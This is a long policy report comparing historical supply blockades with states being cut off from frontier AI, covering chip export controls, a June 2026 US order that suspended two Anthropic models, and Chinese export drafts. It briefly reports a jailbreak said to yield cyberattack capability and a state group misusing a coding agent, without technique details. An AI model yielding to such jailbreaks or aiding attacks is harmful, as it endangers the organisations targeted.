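# Lessons from wartime supply blockades for states denied access to frontier AI

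## Blockades and the ways access to AI can be withdrawn

A state that relies on others for food, fuel or raw materials gives them a way to hurt it. Governments blocked supplies of grain, nitrates, rubber and oil many times in the wars of the twentieth century, and historians and economists have since worked out the effects in some detail. A state can now also lose access to artificial intelligence through another state's decision. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time, known as frontier AI, come from a few firms, mostly American and Chinese, and nearly every other country uses them on those firms' terms. In June 2026 a US licensing order led one such firm, Anthropic, to switch off its two most capable models for all users for almost three weeks.

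In this report, a supplier state is one whose law applies to the firms that make frontier models or the chips they run on. A dependent state gets its frontier AI from firms subject to another state's law. A cut-off is any withdrawal of supply by another state, whatever its legal form.

### Blockade, embargo and export control

A blockade is the use of force, usually by a navy, to stop goods from reaching an enemy. Under the law of war, the blockading state must announce the blockade, enforce it effectively and apply it to ships of every flag, including neutral ones, though belligerents have often stretched these conditions. The Royal Navy used a blockade to cut Germany off from overseas trade during the First World War, and Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes Iran, Cuba and Venezuela as targets of American blockades today.

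An embargo is a state's legal ban on its own people and firms trading with a target. Customs officers and courts at home enforce it, so it needs no warships, but it applies only within the state's jurisdiction, and the target can look for other sellers. Arab oil producers imposed one on the United States and the Netherlands in October 1973 over their support for Israel. The United Nations Charter lists the interruption of economic relations among measures short of armed force (Article 41) and blockade among the operations of air, sea and land forces (Article 42).

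An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. The list usually names a thing, such as a class of chip, and officials decide buyer by buyer whether to grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. A buyer who is always refused is as badly off as under an embargo. The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China this way since October 2022. Its rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they reach further than an ordinary embargo.

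The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it authorise these controls. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two Surrey University researchers, explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that they also let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company's products by writing to the company, which is how the June 2026 order worked. They see a change in what governments control. During the Cold War, a Western committee called COCOM restricted machines and blueprints that might go to the Soviet bloc, whereas the 2026 order restricted the use of a service that was already running.

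### The layers of access to AI

When a state's access to AI is cut off, its losses depend on how it obtained that access. It may use a model on the supplier's machines, hold its own copy of a model, own chips, or rent them.

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and customers use it over the internet, often through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. This is the usual way to reach a leading model. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), classes 45 of 95 notable models released in 2025 as available through an API, more than for any other type of release. Since every request passes through the supplier's machines, the supplier can start refusing requests at any time. In June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski note, customers who reached the two models through large cloud platforms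 lost them at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the model's maker. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without further help. Some firms publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them secret. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Such a rule can stop further copies from being exported, but it doesn't affect copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

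Having enough chips is a demanding condition, though. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of recent years, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 35 of them, and answering questions requires more memory. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the memory needed for the weights but make the model somewhat less accurate.

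A ban on new sales doesn't stop a country from running the chips it already owns in its own data centres, but it gradually falls behind as others add more. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, a state that held a tenth of it when a ban began and bought nothing afterwards would hold 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two, even if all its chips still worked.

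Renting compute means using chips in someone else's data centre over the internet to train or run models of the customer's choice. The rules for renting can be looser than those for sales. The research group Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to limits on the end use and checks against sanctions lists. A Chinese firm may therefore be able to rent chips abroad that nobody is allowed to ship to it, for as long as the owner and the owner's government permit it.

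| Layer | Who can cut it | Speed of the loss | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The firm that runs it, or the government whose law binds that firm | Immediate: the next request fails | Its own data and past answers, and no part of the model |
| Weights | The developer, by withholding the next version; its government, by requiring a licence | None at first; the copy falls behind newer models within months | A working model, as long as there are chips to run it |
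| Chips bought outright | Governments whose law reaches the chips' designers or manufacturers | Gradual, over a year or more | Every chip already delivered |
| Rented compute | The cloud firm, its government, or the government of the country where the chips stand | As soon as the firm closes the account | Its own data and weights, if it kept copies elsewhere |

The layers also depend on one another, which limits how much a state gains by moving between them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks 185 government-backed projects around the world that aim at national control of AI. Its *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, last updated in August 2026, reports that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds a national data centre with Nvidia chips to escape American cloud firms still depends on an American company.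 It does gain something, because a chip owner has far more time than a cloud customer, according to the table.

### Weaponized interdependence

The standard theory of this kind of leverage comes from Farrell and Newman (2019). In *Weaponized interdependence*, they argue that economic networks tend to grow lopsided because newcomers join where most others already are, so traffic collects at a few hubs, each located in some state's territory. This contradicts a common view that globalisation scatters power across many decentralised links until no single state can control them. A state gains power from a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to use that authority. Daniel Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage over the other members of the network.

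The state that controls a hub can shut an adversary out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or leave the adversary connected and watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to send one another payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, without disconnecting anyone. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. A state that expels a user from a hub can no longer see what that user does there.

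The theory fits AI well on the whole. The June 2026 order closed a chokepoint, and the Commerce Department's licensing power is the kind of institution the theory requires. The clearest example of surveillance so far involves a company. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic could detect the group because its work ran through Anthropic's systems, and would have seen nothing if the group had used an open-weight model on its own chips. A supplier state can therefore both watch the users of hosted models and cut them off. It can do the same with rented compute, though the provider may see little more than who is renting and how much. Once weights and chips have been delivered, the supplier can do neither, and its only leverage is withholding the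 next delivery.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Farrell and Newman had a network in mind, whereas the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks are on it, so leaving on its own is almost useless. A ministry can move to a different model without persuading anyone else to move with it, though it bears the switching costs and may get worse answers. With AI, private companies also have more say over whether access is withdrawn. Just Security cites the precedent of Starlink, the satellite internet service whose owner, Elon Musk, could affect the fighting in Ukraine by turning coverage on or off.

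### How concentrated the supply is

Most compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is in the United States. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, puts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The rest is spread across all other countries. The American share is rising, and reached 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18 percent, but many of those chips are less powerful.

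Policy papers often give a higher figure, 90 percent, for the two countries' combined share of the world's frontier compute. CNAS uses this figure, which comes from an Epoch AI study of large chip clusters as of May 2025. That study put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15 percent. The customs estimate is newer and covers more than the largest clusters, so it is the better guide to what smaller countries have.

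Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, wherever the machines were located. A state that rents compute is therefore very likely to rent from one of them, even if the data centre is on its own soil. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, though that figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at roughly a third of China's total compute (its median estimate). China's own industry cannot fill the gap soon either. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

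The balance between the United States and China is more even in models than in chips. CNAS found that American and Chinese companies had made virtually all of the top-ranked models on a public leaderboard in July 2026. Stanford HAI has published two counts of the notable models of 2025, one with 50 American and 30 Chinese models and the other with 59 and 35, a ratio of about five to three in both. South Korea comes next with five in the lower count, and France, Britain and Canada have one each. These counts come from a hand-picked database and do not measure quality, but they show that a dependent state has two countries to choose between for models, compared with hardly more than one for the best chips.

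AI suppliers depend on suppliers of their own. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, including those that American firms design. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals, which chips and data centres need, and has already restricted their export. Some of the most important goods in the world wars also came mainly from one country or region. Before 1914 Chile supplied most of the world's nitrate, and in 1941 nearly all natural rubber came from South-East Asia. Just Security's contrast between AI and commodities, which it describes as having many sellers and few chokepoints, therefore fits grain better than nitrate or rubber.

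### How AI differs from food

Food is the good that blockades are best known for withholding, and AI is unlike it in four main ways.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, whereas a tonne of wheat can be eaten only once. The United States faced the problem of controlling something easily copied in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 Washington had largely dismantled the controls. But running a trained model to get answers, known as inference, uses chip time and electricity for every request, and these cannot be copied.

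AI also improves within months, so a model that was among the best in January may be well behind by December, whereas wheat from one harvest nourishes as well as wheat from the next. Meanwhile, any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research in which better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They estimate that a developer could now spend a few million dollars to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. Over the same years, the cost of training a new frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold each year.

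A government can stockpile grain, oil, chips and model weights, but it can't stockpile access to a model hosted on someone else's computers. Buying more access in advance gets the buyer only a contract, and in June 2026 customers generally had no claim under their contracts.

Finally, people don't need AI to survive, as they do food. Without enough food, they fall ill and die whatever the state of the economy. By contrast, people did nearly all of frontier AI's current work themselves a few years ago. A cut-off could still endanger lives if it disabled software that a hospital or a power grid had come to rely on. Few governments have yet collected data on how many such systems their country has, or whether the operators could go back to the old way of working.

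## Cut-offs of AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, governments and companies have cut users off from three of the four layers, starting with chips, then hosted models, and most recently rented compute. Nobody has yet enforced a limit on exporting the fourth, model weights, though the United States issued one and then dropped it, and China has drafted another.

### Chip controls on China

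In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, restricted chip exports to slow China's military use of AI. The rule covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower data exchange, and sold them legally for about a year.

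BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and judging chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, so Nvidia produced a weaker chip for China, the H20.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 as well, then in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), still sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". According to the Reuters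 report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the controls have helped to keep American firms in the lead, though Chinese rivals are narrowing the gap with workarounds.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rules of 2022 and 2023 applied mainly to China and a few dozen other countries of concern to Washington. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied states.

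| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national cap of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips, with more for buyers that met security conditions |
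| Third | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The second tier was new. It included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Among them was Poland, a NATO ally that had given Washington no obvious cause for complaint but faced a chip ration that neighbouring Germany did not. The rule also contained the short-lived licence requirement for model weights.

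Most of the rule's obligations were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after industry and partner governments protested, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department complained that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The administration instead made deals with individual countries, including Gulf states that accepted terms in return for chips. BIS did not formally remove the rule from its regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied, because some restated older guidance.

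No country ever hit a cap under the Diffusion Rule, but second-tier governments learned from it how quickly a regulation they had no say in could move them from unrestricted chip purchases to rationing.

### Exclusions by companies

Firms have also shut users out without citing any government order. OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but many Chinese developers reached them through intermediaries. In June 2024 the company warned them by email that it would start blocking requests from unsupported countries on 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, kept serving its Chinese business customers, so the loss was only partial. Chinese AI firms offered free or discounted service to developers who switched to them.

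In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers located in China to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported country, wherever those companies operated. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore lost access, although Singapore was a supported country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could oblige such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. BIS used a similar ownership test fourteen months later.

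The Nayara Energy case involved email and office software, not AI. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara, an Indian oil refiner 49 percent owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. A few days later Nayara's staff lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. The legal reason for the suspension remains unclear. Nayara told the court that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft gave little public explanation beyond saying that it was in talks with the EU about keeping the service running.

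On either account, a European measure led an American company to stop serving an Indian one. A software firm has to obey the law wherever it does business, so a dependent state may have to worry about other governments besides that of its supplier's home country.

### The June 2026 order, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to a group of companies and agencies so that they could repair their systems first. In early June it released two successors. Mythos 5 went to a limited group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure operators, and Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, went to the general public. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had also just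 offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the company's summary, which said it had to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick backed the demand with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

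The order restricted access by citizenship, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check. It covered a French engineer working in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. A ban by location would have been much easier to obey, because a company can estimate a user's country from their internet address and block whole countries, as OpenAI did with China. Any answer Anthropic sent might have gone to a foreigner without a licence, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

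The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, while Fable 5 stayed off. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported the release. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public worldwide on 1 July, with new safeguards. Foreign cyber-defenders had to wait longer. Only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos 5 on 8 July, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), another Reuters report. The figure of almost three weeks is therefore right for the general public but too low for the foreign users who most wanted the model.

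### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers call a letter like the one Anthropic received an "is informed" letter. It is confidential, and its licence requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation needs. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that, unlike licence decisions, these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

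BIS had used the letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, so Just Security's lawyers regard the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published on 16 June, also fits its legal basis poorly. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the licence requirement applied to foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared.

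A more basic doubt is whether anything was exported at all. Two kinds of export under American law might apply. One is sending a controlled item abroad. The other, a "deemed export", is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

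The government has two possible replies. The first is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology if a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard Law Review's essay finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the second, that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it could justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones.

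The House seems to have shared the doubt. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use by foreigners and would hardly be needed if existing law already covered such use. A legal technology company sued the government over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal case would have been little help to a customer abroad in June, because Anthropic had complied within hours and a court needs weeks at best.

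### What prompted the order

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its product ahead of safety.

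Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said a tester had found a technique that worked in one specific context and turned up a handful of minor software flaws. It added that the government already knew of the flaws and that users could get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The New York Times later reported that some of the officials involved had come to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading because other public models could produce similar results, according to *The Anthropic episode* by Théodore Christakis (2026), a law professor at Grenoble.

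Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell which account of the flaw is right.

The government's hostility to Anthropic is easier to document. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request. Officials were evidently worried about the hacking abilities of new models in general, even if the quarrel with Anthropic made them quicker to punish the company.

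### Was the order aimed at other states?

Many European politicians took the order as an attack on Europe. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch", and leading figures on the French right and left drew the same conclusion about dependence on American technology.

Christakis had criticised the order for sorting people by nationality, but he rejects the idea that Washington was targeting Europe. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, including Americans. He reviews the other laws officials might have used and finds none that would have let them shut down a model inside the United States as quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to compelling production than to stopping it. Export controls were available immediately, and by nature they apply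 to foreigners. As a result, American users lost access as well.

His argument holds for the order itself. There is no public sign that the United States asked any foreign government for anything in exchange for restoring access, and a threat without a demand cannot coerce. The later exemptions fit his argument less well. When officials could let some users back in, they put American organisations first. The EU had lost its promised access within days of getting it, and foreign safety institutes were shut out too. Putting friendly countries behind nationals is milder than coercion, but it still leaves those countries worse off.

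Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, found that companies were looking for fallback options, especially in Europe, and that many more American firms were talking about open-source models. A hospital or bank preparing for another interruption has to plan for the same loss of access, whatever the motive for the cut-off.

### Government review of new models

The June order also changed the meaning of a policy that President Trump had set by executive order ten days earlier, on 2 June. That policy asked developers to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly set 90 days. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" who could use a model early. The scheme was voluntary, and the text expressly ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement.

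OpenAI, for example, released a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the executive order had called for, but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a firm critic of the president, but Kahn, a business journalist, had described the arrangement in July as essentially a licensing regime whose rules officials invented as they went along. The center accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to write the conditions into law,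 with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

The secrecy is a particular problem for foreign governments because they cannot see what checks a model must pass before it reaches their citizens, how long those checks take, or who counts as a trusted partner. Delaying a model for everyone except trusted partners requires no formal order, and an excluded state may learn of the delay only when a release fails to arrive.

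### China's plans for its own models

A dependent state that turns to Chinese models may face limits there too. In the month before 8 July 2026, officials of China's commerce ministry met leading AI firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Three unnamed people described the talks to Reuters. The officials considered limits on both closed and more open models, though these might apply only to future models. One of the three sources also mentioned making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

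On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. It would ban outright the export of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The government could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, according to *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

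The draft controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, or foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. A ministry spokesperson promised nearly automatic licences for developers who publish AI technology as open source, as CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reported.

Washington's June order stopped people from using a model that never left American machines, whereas the Chinese draft would leave such use alone and regulate transfers of the technology, including its installation on servers abroad. Whatever Beijing intends, this favours remote use, which a supplier can most easily monitor and shut off. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own chips is safe from both risks, but the draft would give Beijing more say over whether the ministry could get the next model.

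Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, an interim requirement that lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It covers outright sales, licences for use abroad and changes of control to a foreign owner. So far it has not been much of an obstacle. By 22 October the AI firms DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final catalogue seems to be still pending.

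### The American debate over Chinese models

The United States has begun to worry about its own dependence on Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies use because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading closed ones. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, officials in July were considering procurement limits and security warnings as alternatives to a ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology.

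Putting a company on the Entity List might achieve less than supporters hope. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and anyone can still download its models. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list in response to recent accusations of distillation. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

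The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported their findings on 20 November after a seven-month investigation of firms including Airbnb and DoorDash. They compared Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The committees warned that Chinese firms sell below cost with state support, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They want the government to help build American alternatives and to find out which models companies are using.

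The comparison with Huawei holds for the cost of removal but less well for the supplier's leverage. Telephone networks need spare parts and updates from the maker for years, but a downloaded model keeps working if its maker stops supplying it. The committees stress that users can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products until nobody can trace its origin. This makes a ban on Chinese models hard for Washington to enforce, and it would also make the models hard for Beijing to take away.

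### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had long been able to rent abroad the chips they could not import. By late 2026 attention had settled on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips, as Katie McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. A new BIS rule came into force on 19 November. Its aim, according to the bureau's announcement (2026), is to keep buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

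The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies based elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent is in one of these places. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, about the capacity of 760 H100 chips. That is small for a modern data centre, and Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add up the capacity of sites they have linked to work as one. An owner who takes on large Chinese customers after buying the chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

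This design avoids the question that troubled lawyers in June, because BIS does not claim that renting out a chip is an export. It controls the sale or transfer of the chip itself, which is plainly within its powers, and sets conditions on the buyer's future customers. Morrison Foerster, however, sees room to contest what the bureau now asserts about the legality of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely.

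Another part of the rule matters more for most dependent states. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also counts five additional countries. Britain treated Germany's neutral neighbours in much the same way during the First World War, when it rationed their imports to stop re-exports to the enemy. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States if the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for permission to buy chips that an American cloud firm can install in the same country without a licence. If the Malaysian government wants computing power quickly, it has a reason to rent it from American firms,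 even though rented access is the kind a supplier can end fastest.

The rule also formally removed most of what was left of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights. The American control list now has no entry specifically for weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the technology that fits export-control law best, because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department could therefore probably still restrict a particular developer's weights with another "is informed" letter. Foreign customers have lost a published threshold that they could have used to tell which models were at risk.

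## Four views of what a cut-off can achieve

The American measures of the past four years rest on an assumption that withholding AI limits what other states can do. Strategists and economists argued over the same assumption long before AI, when the goods were cotton, credit and grain. Four positions recur in the argument:

- **Leverage:** whoever controls the supply of an important good can badly hurt those who need it, and can sometimes make them give way.
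- **Substitution:** buyers find other ways to meet their needs, so a cut-off does less than its planners expect.
- **Self-supply:** dependence on foreigners is unsafe whatever their present intentions, so a state should make for itself what it can't do without.
- **Bargaining:** a state can keep its access through contracts, alliances and a wide choice of suppliers.

Writers on leverage and substitution mostly advise the supplier state, and their work on AI is mostly about China. Writers on self-supply and bargaining advise dependent states such as India, Japan and the members of the European Union. China makes its own frontier models and some of its own chips, so conclusions about how it copes with chip controls may not hold for a country that makes neither.

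### Control of supply as leverage

In 1861 the Confederate states, which grew most of the cotton that Britain's mills spun, held back their exports. Their leaders reasoned that the seller of something indispensable can set the terms of sale. According to Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, they hoped that a shortage would cause unemployment in the North and force the Union to recognise the Confederacy, and that the threat of a cotton famine would keep Britain neutral or even bring it in on the Southern side. A cut-off of AI would look more like this than like a naval blockade, because the supplier would withhold its own product instead of intercepting shipments.

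Before the First World War, Britain's Admiralty worked out a more ambitious plan. The historian Nicholas Lambert reconstructed it in *Planning Armageddon* (2012), and Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014) examine its logic in *Roundtable Review*. Every industrial economy had come to depend on a world trading system of telegraph cables, bank credit, insurance and merchant ships, and British firms dominated that system. The planners expected that shutting Germany out of it would cause a shock severe enough to end the war quickly. Britain would suffer too, but it could keep using the system itself, and Germany could not do the same to Britain in return.

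A Hoover Institution review of Lambert's book shows how exposed Germany was. German firms paid for foreign goods with short-term credit raised in London, and British ships, insured in Britain, carried German trade. The neutral countries did not have enough ships to replace the British ones.

The plan also had legal and military attractions. Under the old law of blockade, the navy had to know who owned a cargo and where it was going. That was difficult by 1900, when a shipload of wheat could be sold by telegram in mid-ocean, but cutting off credit and insurance avoided the problem. A short war suited Britain, because Germany's industrial strength would count for more the longer the fighting lasted. The financial panic of 1907, which spread from New York to much of the world, seemed to confirm that the system was fragile enough for a shock to work.

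Lambert argues that in 1912 the government made this plan the core of its strategy for a major war. John Coogan and other historians dispute that. The plan was barely tested, because the government put it into effect in August 1914 and backed down within weeks after protests from British business and neutral countries, especially the United States.

After the war some statesmen hoped the threat of a cut-off alone would be enough. Woodrow Wilson, campaigning for the League of Nations in September 1919, described a complete boycott as an "economic, peaceful, silent, deadly remedy". He thought that no modern nation could resist the pressure, and that the League would therefore rarely need to use force.

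The present case for controls on AI is more modest. Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, presented it to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* on 11 June, the day before Anthropic received its letter. He grants that China has excellent engineers, ample energy and a government willing to spend. But he expects compute to decide the contest, because developers with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" because Huawei can make only a small fraction of what American firms produce.

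The leverage lasts only if the supplier closes the ways around it, and much of Feith's testimony is about those gaps. He considers chipmaking equipment perhaps the most important, since finished chips give China compute today but the machines would let it make its own chips for years. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, focuses on lithography tools, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Chinese firms have begun to make near-frontier chips with older tools that the controls don't fully cover. AEI wants the United States and its allies to stop China from buying more of these tools or upgrading those it has.

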